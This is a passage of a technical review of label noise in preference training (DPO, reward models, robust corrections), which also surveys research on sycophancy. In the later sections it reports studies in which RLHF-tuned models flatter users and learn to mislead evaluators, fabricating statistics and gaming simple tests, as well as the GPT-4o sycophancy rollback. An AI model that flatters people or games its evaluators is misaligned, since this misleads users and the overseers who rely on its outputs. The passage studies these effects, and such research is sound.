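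In theory, however, some of this noise would do no damage. Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the large model's scores as her rewards. Judging by the settings that Gao and colleagues report, about 21% of her labels on the summaries and 29% on the conversations would count as noise, yet with unlimited labels of this kind, DPO recovers the intended optimum. The "noise-free" labels come from an annotator who always prefers the higher-scoring response, and they push DPO too far from the reference policy. The win rate includes no penalty for that distance, so it can fall simply because the model stops at the intended optimum.

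Raising β did not protect the model against label noise, and in some cases it lowered the win rate further. This would be expected if flipped labels already keep the model too close to the reference policy. For IPO, a smaller β exactly corrects for a constant flip rate. Stronger dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also clearly harmed the model.

### Smaller gaps, similar rankings

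Wu trained reward models instead of tuning a policy. The two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, learned from about 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF after Wu randomly reversed up to half of the labels. These reversals came on top of any errors already in the dataset. For example, if 25% of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 30% of all labels would raise the share of wrong labels to 40%.

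Wu measured the signal as the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses on test pairs. This gap halved at 16% corruption for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. With unlimited labels, the gap would halve at a flip rate of 25% for a weak preference, 19% when one response is preferred 90% of the time, and 8% when it is preferred 99% of the time. The larger model's figure is above all three rates, possibly because Wu trained for only one pass over the data, which may have left the gaps short of their full size even in the model trained on clean labels.

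The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% corruption and 4.5 points at 30%, and it reached chance only at 50%. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check can miss seriously corrupted labels. But accuracy measures whether rewards are in the right order, and flipping labels at a constant rate shrinks the gaps between rewards without changing their order, so a small drop in accuracy also means that most of the ranking survived.

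With 30% of the labels corrupted, the smaller model ranked 20% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, so about 12% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right.

Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. Another language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu picked the one that a given reward model scored highest. Wu then scored the chosen responses with the reward model trained on the original labels. Selecting with a reward model trained on clean labels raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so these losses come from changes in the ranking, not from changes in the size of the gaps between scores.

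A developer who tracked only the corrupted reward models' own scores would miss this. Those scores rose for the selected responses as the number of candidates grew, even at 50% corruption, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two.

Luo and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They then used a separate reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained for two passes over the same data with no reversed labels. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs that the implied reward ranks the same way as the unaltered labels.

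| Labels reversed | Win rate, one pass | Accuracy, one pass | Win rate, two passes | Accuracy, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 33.6% | 65.5% | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 65.7% | 41.7% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 65.9% | 34.5% | 65.3% |

After two passes, reversing 30% of the labels had lowered the win rate by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 1.4 points. After one pass, accuracy hadn't fallen. Longer training offset some of the harm, since two passes with 20% of labels reversed produced a better model than one pass with none reversed. Random errors therefore seem to have hurt mainly by keeping the policy too close to the reference policy. A developer could test this by measuring each model's KL divergence from the reference policy, and could then try a smaller β before trying a special loss function.

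### Whether it matters which labels are wrong

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their three kinds of noise at a given noise rate. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the same for DPO on Anthropic's data. With 40% of labels wrong, DPO's win rate was 53.4% when the flip rate was constant and 53.5% when close pairs had more errors.

Wu found that reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it mostly intact. With the closest pairs reversed, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as after randomly reversing half of all labels (44%). With the clearest pairs reversed, it ranked 23% differently.

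The two designs treat close pairs differently. Under stochastic noise, the chance of a wrong label approaches 50% as the gap shrinks but never exceeds it, so at worst the labels on close pairs contain no information. Wu reversed every label in the closest group, so those labels consistently favour the worse response. An annotator who wavers on close calls doesn't produce such data, but one with a fixed bias might, for example by always choosing the longer response when the quality is similar.

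This explains how Wu's corruption can do more harm than random errors at the same rate, but not why the clear pairs mattered so little. If the reward depends on one feature, and the differences in that feature between paired responses are normally distributed, the clearest 30% of pairs supply 58% to 78% of the reward model's gradient at the start of training, depending on how strong the preferences are. The closest 30% supply 2% to 7%. Reversing the clear pairs should therefore make such a model learn the opposite of the intended reward. Wu suggests that close pairs drive more of the learning. That can be true of correct labels late in training, when the model already fits the clear pairs, but a reversed label on a clear pair gets nearly full weight. The finding needs an independent replication before developers rely on it.

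In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the intended reward is a known weighted sum of features, so they could measure the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. They averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%:

| How labels were reversed | Angle with no reversed labels | Angle with DPO on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9° | 22° |
| More often when an irrelevant feature was high | 9° | 34° |

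The result in the second row holds only when the features have a skewed distribution. With normally distributed features, the two kinds of error did about the same harm. At a 40% flip rate in the skewed case, DPO's angle reached 58°, and none of the corrections tested recovered the right direction. A separate simulation reversed labels only on pairs where the annotator would choose correctly at least 97% of the time. Reversing 5% to 10% of all labels in this way left DPO with an angle of 9°, about twice the 4° it had with correct labels.

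The kind of noise can also affect a correction method when it doesn't affect DPO. In tests by Zhu and colleagues at 40% noise, the correction method Dr. DPO scored 61.8% when labels were flipped at the same rate for all pairs and 58.5% when close pairs had more errors. Their own method fell from 65.9% to 62.5%.

### Why random labels made the model worse

When half of the labels were wrong, Gao and colleagues' tuned model won fewer than half of its comparisons with the reference policy. In theory, training should have left the model unchanged, because with unlimited data, random labels favour neither response in any pair.

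Most pairs in a real dataset have only one label, so random variation in the labels doesn't average out for a given pair. DPO raises the probability of whichever response the label happened to favour. Sampling error alone should not lower the average reward, though. If two responses start out equally probable and one is better, random labels will favour each half the time, so the gains and losses in reward should cancel on average.

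A more likely cause is that the policy uses the same parameters for all responses. The reference policy already writes fluent summaries, and most arbitrary changes to its parameters would probably make them worse. Both responses in a pair can also lose probability to texts that nobody compared. Wu's best-of-N test supports this explanation. It did not change the language model's parameters, and random labels removed the benefit of selection but did no further harm.

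The scoring rule may contribute as well. Gao and colleagues count a win only when the tuned model's response scores strictly higher, so a tie counts against it. If the two models sometimes write the same summary, a model unchanged by training would score slightly below 50%.

### How the corrections work

Robust DPO and conservative DPO both use one flip rate for all pairs, while FA-DPO estimates a rate from features such as length. Other methods try to identify unreliable pairs during training or make the policy cautious about all pairs.

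Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the pairs on which the 11-billion-parameter model predicted one winner with high confidence. At a threshold of 80%, this filter removed more than half of the data but improved the results under stochastic and Gaussian noise. It didn't help with random noise, because clear pairs are then mislabelled as often as close ones. The confidence came from the same model that defined the correct labels, so a developer with an ordinary reward model should expect a smaller improvement.

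*RW-DPO*, the reliability-weighting method from Luo and colleagues, uses the policy it is training to judge how reliable each label is. A label keeps its full weight if the policy's implied reward agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. In the language-model test, a label lost weight when the implied reward gap contradicted it by more than 0.85 standard deviations, using an estimate of the standard deviation that limits the influence of extreme gaps. The consistency proof relies on reversing some labels, but with the settings used for the language model every weight stayed above one half, so RW-DPO discounted labels without reversing any.

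Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, mix three losses for each pair. One follows the recorded label, the second follows its reverse, and the third discourages any large gap, which suits a tie. The mixture depends on

z = ( gap in implied reward − average gap ) / standard deviation of the gaps

where the gap is positive if the policy agrees with the label. A high z favours the recorded label, a low z favours its reverse, and a z near zero gives more weight to the tie. Because the formula subtracts the average, a pair can have a negative z even though the policy agrees with its label, if it agrees less than usual. Luo and colleagues leave out this subtraction so that a negative value always means disagreement.

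Both methods, like the likelihood with flips, risk confirming the policy's own mistakes. Cho and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary DPO and apply only the corrections that the evidence clearly supports. RW-DPO also uses ordinary DPO for the first 7% of its updates.

*ROPO* can discard suspicious pairs or reduce their weight but can't reverse their labels. *Dr. DPO* assumes that the true data distribution is close to the recorded one, and accounts for an unfavourable case within that range by reweighting whole pairs. *PORT*, the method from Zhu and colleagues, instead weights individual tokens, on the grounds that a wrong label doesn't make every word of a response misleading.

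Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the worst-case idea to preference probabilities alone. Their method, *DPO-PRO*, needs an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer the first response. It then trains on the least favourable probability within a range around q:

q ± √( ρ · q(1 − q) )

The parameter ρ sets the width of the range, and the sign is whichever opposes the policy's current preference. At ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 90% in favour of a response becomes about 80% if the policy already favours that response. Any preference weaker than 65% does not move an unrestricted policy. If annotators have a 75% preference and 20% of labels are wrong, the recorded preference is 65%, so the policy learns nothing from that pair. Like conservative DPO, DPO-PRO therefore adds to the shrinkage from flipped labels. If a pair has a single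 label, q is 0 or 1, the range has no width, and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

### What the tests found

The table gives results with 30% of labels reversed. Scores are comparable only within a row because the papers evaluated models differently. Luo et al. and Cho et al. compared each model with a DPO model trained on unaltered labels, Kim et al. compared each model's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset, and Zhu et al. used a GPT model as the judge.

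| Method | Assumption about errors | Model and source | DPO | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | One known flip rate | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Luo and colleagues | 34.5% | 40.0% |
| Conservative DPO | One known flip rate | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Luo and colleagues | 34.5% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | Each label is right, reversed or a tie | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Luo and colleagues | 34.5% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | Most labels are right | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Luo and colleagues | 34.5% | 55.1% |
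| Dr. DPO | True data lie close to the recorded data | Llama-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues | 56.8% | 61.6% |
| DPO-PRO | Preference probabilities are roughly known | Phi-3-mini, Kim and colleagues | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| ROPO | Some pairs are too unreliable to use fully | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Cho and colleagues | – | 56.9% |
| FA-DPO | Flip rate depends on features of the pair | Not among the methods compared | – | – |

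Even when given the true flip rate, robust DPO recovered only some of the points DPO lost to label noise: 3.5 of 4.1 with 10% of labels reversed, 4.9 of 8.3 with 20%, and 5.5 of 15.5 with 30%. The theoretical guarantee of full recovery holds only with unlimited labels.

Conservative DPO scored below ordinary DPO at every flip rate in this test, which is consistent with it pushing preferences further towards 50%. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite on Llama-2-7B, where conservative DPO scored 60.5% against DPO's 56.8%. The two models may have been at different stages of training. The Qwen model was still improving with more training, so pushing its preferences towards 50% held it back. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the Llama model was memorising wrong labels, and conservative DPO would limit that by setting a finite target for each label.

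RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did not score worse as more labels were reversed. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels reversed, RW-DPO scored 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1%, and PLC-DPO stayed at about 54%. We can have some confidence in the PLC-DPO figures because a competing group obtained them with the original code and 2,000 test prompts. In Cho and colleagues' noise test, PLC-DPO scored 61.9% and ROPO 56.9% with 30% of labels reversed. That test had only 80 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about 11 points, and it is uncertain which method is better.

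The reward-model scores show no advantage for DPO-PRO at 30% noise, although Kim and colleagues write that it beats the other methods at every noise level. It leads at 60% noise, with 24.1% against 21.8% for DPO, but at that rate most of the recorded preferences are reversed. For instance, a 90% preference becomes 42%. A method that learns less from such labels does better for that reason alone.

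In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a public health programme. Without noise, DPO-PRO scored 35.3% and DPO 55.0%. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO scored 63.9% and DPO 45.0%. It is hard to see why noisy labels would nearly double DPO-PRO's score, so random variation may account for much of the difference.

### Beating DPO and recovering the intended reward

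Removing every reversed label would bring DPO back to 50% in the test by Luo and colleagues. RW-DPO scored 55.1%, so it must do more than remove reversed labels.

The method removed little of the noise. At a 30% flip rate, it reduced the weight of about 30% of the wrong labels and 13% of the correct ones. Among the labels that kept their full weight, 26% were still wrong. DPO trained on labels with 20% errors scored 41.7%, so reducing errors from 30% to 26% can't explain the method's score of 55.1%. The method was also less accurate on test pairs than ordinary DPO (61.2% compared with 65.3%), while conservative DPO had the highest accuracy (66.9%) and the lowest win rate.

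Reducing the weight of labels that contradict the policy may help because it lets the policy move further from the reference in the direction it already favours, and this model was still gaining from further movement. If so, ordinary DPO with a smaller β or a third pass might do as well. A fair comparison would tune β for each method, or compare intended reward at the same KL divergence, as Rafailov and colleagues did when they introduced DPO.

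Researchers also disagree about whether PLC-DPO finds the wrong labels. Cho and colleagues report that, with 20% of labels reversed, a randomly chosen reversed pair received a higher flip weight than an unreversed one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Luo and colleagues found that the share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on reversed pairs equalled the flip rate, as it would if the corrections were random. However, they calculated PLC-DPO's weights from the finished model after two passes, when it may have already memorised many wrong labels, which would hide them. They measured the weights for their own method, RW-DPO, during the second pass, so the comparison favours it.

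The simulations measure closeness to the intended reward directly. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, the average error in the learned weights, relative to the size of the true ones, was:

| Method | Relative error | Angle to the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on correct labels | 0.16 | 9° |
| DPO | 0.63 | 22° |
| Robust DPO | 0.41 | 22° |
| Likelihood with flips | 0.39 | 21° |
| RW-DPO | 0.38 | 22° |

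The corrections mostly restored the size of the reward gaps but hardly changed their direction, so they barely improved the ranking of responses in these experiments. The best correction still left more than twice the error of training on correct labels. Luo and colleagues also tuned every method on a set of correctly labelled pairs, which a developer with inconsistent annotators doesn't have.

Injected errors are also easier to correct than natural ones because researchers usually reverse labels independently and at a constant rate, as robust DPO assumes. Real annotators make more errors on some pairs than on others, and may share a bias.

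Tests on unaltered data give ambiguous evidence about natural labelling errors. When Cho and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback without adding label noise, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.7% of its comparisons with DPO. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the loss that reverses labels cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%. Either the dataset contains many wrong labels, or training partly against the labels helps for a different reason. Wrong labels are quite possible because, according to Wu, correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback made the ratings favour a different response in nearly half of the examples.

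A method that does well on one dataset may also do poorly on others. ROPO's win rate against DPO averaged 59.6% on unaltered UltraFeedback, but only 46.7% across all the combinations of datasets, models and benchmarks that Cho and colleagues tested, with a low of 12.7%.

Cho and colleagues studied human disagreement using MultiPref, a dataset with several labels per pair. On average, PLC-DPO gave a tie a weight of 8.1% when annotators agreed, 9.0% when they diverged and 10.0% when most of them called the pair a tie. The differences go in the right direction, but they are too small to change the training much. Artificial ties had a clearer effect. When they replaced 30% of the pairs with responses that had equal scores, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of its comparisons with DPO trained on the same data.

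### New pairs or repeated labels

A developer who distrusts her labels can also buy more of them. Suppose annotators have a fixed preference but label against it 20% of the time, and she can afford three labels for every pair she now has. She could have each pair labelled three times and keep the majority label, or have three times as many pairs labelled once each.

The majority of three is wrong if two or three of the labels are wrong:

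3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

This nearly halves the flip rate, but labelling new pairs still gives a better robust DPO bound. In that bound, a label with flip rate ε is equivalent to (1 − 2ε)² clean labels.

| Use of three labels | Flip rate | Value in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three new pairs, one label each | 20% | 3 · 0.6² = 1.08 |
| One pair, majority of three | 10.4% | 0.792² = 0.63 |

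By the same calculation, with δ = 1 − 2ε, a majority vote of three labels on one pair is worth (3 − δ²)² / 12 times as much as three new pairs. This ratio is one third when annotators make no errors and rises towards three quarters as their labels become random, so the majority vote is worth less than three new pairs at any flip rate. The true ratio may differ because the bound is an upper limit on the error, and a new pair may cost more than a repeated label if good prompts are scarce.

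Majority voting causes a second problem when annotators are inconsistent because their preferences are weak. If an annotator prefers a response 75% of the time, the majority of three labels favours it 84% of the time. DPO would then learn a gap of 1.69 instead of 1.10. The effect is larger for strong preferences, so no single β corrects it exactly.

Keeping all three labels as separate training examples avoids this distortion. In a linear model with a few features and plenty of pairs, three labels on one pair are then about as informative, on average, as single labels on three pairs. A language model has far more to learn, so it still benefits from the variety of new prompts.

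Repeat labels are more useful for measurement than for training. Retests give a limit on the flip rate and an estimate of lasting disagreement, which single labels on new pairs can't provide without further assumptions about the reward.

The developer can also use repeated labels to build the reliable test set that was assumed in the simulations. If annotators slip on 20% of labels, the majority of nine labels is wrong on only 2% of pairs. A test set of 500 pairs would need 4,500 labels. The developer could use this set to choose ε for robust DPO or a threshold for RW-DPO. Since accuracy and win rate moved in opposite directions in the language-model test, she should use some of those labels to compare the tuned models' own responses.

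These figures depend on the slips being independent, since a majority vote can't remove a bias that all nine annotators share.

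## Records and deployed systems: errors that annotators repeat

A user writes that he turned down a pay rise because a higher tax band would have cut his take-home pay. One response explains that the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. The other congratulates him on a sensible decision. On reflection, annotators would choose the correction 90% of the time. But the congratulation is pleasant to read, and on pairs of this type 60% of the recorded labels reverse the choice that reflection would produce. The formula for flipped labels gives a recorded preference for the correction of

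p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p = 0.6 − 0.2 · 0.9 = 42%

Most labels now favour the congratulation, so DPO learns to prefer it. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the tuned model corrects the user only 4% of the time. Since p′ − ½ equals (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), the learned preference reverses whenever the error flips more than half of the labels on a type of pair, even if nearly all the other labels in the dataset are correct.

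The remedies for chance errors don't help. Even if the errors are independent, the majority of nine labels favours the correction on 31% of such pairs. Robust DPO takes a flip rate as an input, and a developer would probably use the average for the dataset. If these pairs make up a tenth of the data and the flip rate elsewhere is 5%, the average is 10.5%. Robust DPO's estimate of the preference is then 40%, which is slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected labels.

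Retests also miss an error that an annotator makes every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that annotators who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and that quality checks based on agreement between annotators do not remove it. Such a check could exclude the one annotator who noticed the mistake.

### Agreement, length and confidence in preference records

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of its causes, examined 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the annotators' choices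 for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal.

An effect of that size can still matter after tuning. If agreeing responses win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, DPO at β = 0.1 turns a reference policy that agrees half the time into one that agrees 92% of the time. In practice, the responses being compared usually differ in other ways too. If agreeing means saying something false, the penalty for falsehood could cancel the bonus for agreement.

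*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive or verbose. It also cites a model that wrote longer answers of lower quality after being trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange upvotes.

A user may be right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time. Each margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

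| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Margin | Margin on valid factual claims | Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the simple theory that annotators teach models to flatter. But the many ties in agreement make the preference look weaker than it is. Among pairs whose responses differed in agreement, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures don't control for other qualities, so the more agreeable responses may have won partly because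 they were correct.

The datasets disagree in the last column, which comes closest to measuring a harmful bias. Some of the difference could be chance, since a category could qualify for the analysis with just over 100 comparisons, and at that size the margin of error would exceed 10 points. The annotators' roles also differed. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may believe the misconception in it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

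### How tuning amplifies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues derive how much tuning changes the rate of agreement with a false belief. Suppose the reference policy agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses and m₀ the average over its corrections, where r is the learned reward. (Their own β is the reciprocal of the one here.) Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / ( p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ )

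The 56% preference for agreement corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.24. If the reference policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, tuning raises this rate to 29% at β = 0.5 and to 74% at β = 0.1. If the reference policy agreed only once in a thousand replies, the rate after tuning at β = 0.1 would be about 1%. The same labels therefore lead to far fewer false replies when the model rarely agreed with the false belief before tuning.

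When β is large, agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, whether they do depends on the average log-odds in comparisons between the two kinds of response. Agreeing responses can therefore be favoured in most pairs and still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine agreeing responses each beat the correction 55% of the time, and a tenth is so offensive that it wins only 5% of the time. If the ten are equally common, the average log-odds favour the correction by 0.11.

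At a smaller β, the highest rewards dominate, which can change the direction of the effect. In this example, tuning reduces agreement only if β is above about 3. At lower values, the policy drops the offensive response and produces more of the other nine. DPO's usual β of 0.1 is far below 3, so the average alone would be a poor guide.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several responses, sampling more responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The experiment confirms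 that a biased reward changes behaviour in the predicted direction, but it does not trace the bias to particular annotators.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops tuning from increasing agreement. It subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the 56% example, the amount subtracted equals the 0.24 advantage, and the tuned model then agrees 20% of the time, like the reference policy. To apply the correction, the developer has to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect which responses agree with them, and the preference labels don't record either. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested how well the correction preserves the other benefits of tuning.

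Sharma and colleagues found mixed results when they studied Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant. Using its reward model to select the best of up to 32 responses made two of three kinds of sycophancy less common. Reinforcement learning made some kinds more common, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand, so earlier training must have contributed.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

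A response can also win because its error is hard to see. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive responses that endorsed them. The Claude 2 reward model preferred these responses to a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still preferred the false response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who had not written the prompts and could not look anything up also preferred truthful responses less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

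Wen and colleagues tested whether tuning makes a model better at making its mistakes look correct. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Both tasks have reliable answers, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval.

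The researchers tuned seven-billion-parameter models with PPO, using three sources of reward. A task-specific reward model was trained on untimed human judgements of answers to the reading questions, and a general one was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

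Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. These time limits applied to the evaluation, not to the judgements used for training. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning.

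| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After tuning, evaluators approved more outputs, but correctness barely changed. The tuned reading model produced made-up statistics and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The tuned programming model produced code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the evaluator wrongly accepted the tuned model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not the untuned model's attempt, which passed 58.3%.

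When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself. In the task-specific result, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A reward model trained on their verdicts would learn to favour the wrong answers. The result comes from small models and from PPO, and the size of the effect with DPO is not yet known.

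### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon found the updated model too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day, which took about a day.

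OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, which did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

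OpenAI released the model because it scored well on standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward signal, so a bias in those ratings would have made both the training and the test look successful.

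The episode shows that user approval can lead a developer away from its stated aims, since OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy. But it isn't evidence about the effects of inconsistent labels, because OpenAI did not report whether users rated the same response the same way twice, and a user who enjoys flattery every time is consistent. It also provides little evidence about DPO, because OpenAI describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and a thumbs-up rates a single response instead of comparing two. OpenAI also made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

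OpenAI said that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the effect on real users could differ.

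### Can behaviour reveal which choices are errors?

All of these studies had some outside standard of what counts as an error. In a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks what we could infer without one. In his "easy goal inference problem", we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He argues that nobody knows how to do this in general.

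Predicting the annotator's behaviour more accurately doesn't help, because a perfect model would also reproduce her mistakes. To do better than she does, a system must know which parts of her behaviour to discard, so Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair". Asking her doesn't solve the problem either, because the table of her behaviour already includes everything she would say about her own mistakes.

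Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn this into a formal result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that converts any reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) equals what she does. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner fits, because a planner can output that behaviour whatever the reward is.

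The usual response would be to choose the simplest explanation. Suppose the annotator from the necklace example always picks the longer answer. At least three very simple explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | She picks what she wants |
| Short answers | She picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer answer regardless |

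Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A short addition to the program for any explanation that fits can compute her behaviour and rewrite it in one of these three forms, so all three are within a small constant of the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

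Most of us would accept that she wants short answers but mistakes a tidy list for effort when she is tired. That explanation is probably longer than any of the three, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. The proofs also assume a programming language in which the rewriting steps are short. Even so, the result about opposite rewards shows that labels and a preference for simple explanations won't identify what an annotator intended.

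Both works allow for a more hopeful view. Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about people's rewards and planners, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Since behaviour alone can't justify those judgements, people must already share what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*.

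Some of these assumptions are modest. Wen and colleagues assumed only that several people with unlimited time understand a passage better than one person with three minutes, and this was enough to measure the size and direction of the evaluators' errors. The earlier assumption that annotators flip fewer than half of their labels is just as simple, but the tax example shows that it can be true for the dataset as a whole and still be false for one type of pair.

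An acceptable assumption is harder to find when there is no better judgement to compare against. The regression by Sharma and colleagues estimates how much annotators favour agreement, but the same coefficient could describe a lapse or a sincere taste for supportive replies. Most people would call it a lapse when the subject is tax bands, but they might disagree if a grieving user said that nothing could have saved his father. Modest assumptions can therefore be enough for questions with checkable answers, but much of what people ask an assistant for is advice, comfort or style.

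### What still depends on human comparisons

Developers say little about how much they rely on human preference comparisons. In 2025, OpenAI said its reward signals were based on factors including correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its guidelines and whether users like a response, but it did not give their weights. It also used side-by-side comparisons to test new models before release.

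Human comparisons remain a substantial business. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and supplier work out what they want. He also reports that Arena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses. That revenue shows demand for human judgements for evaluation, but not necessarily for training.

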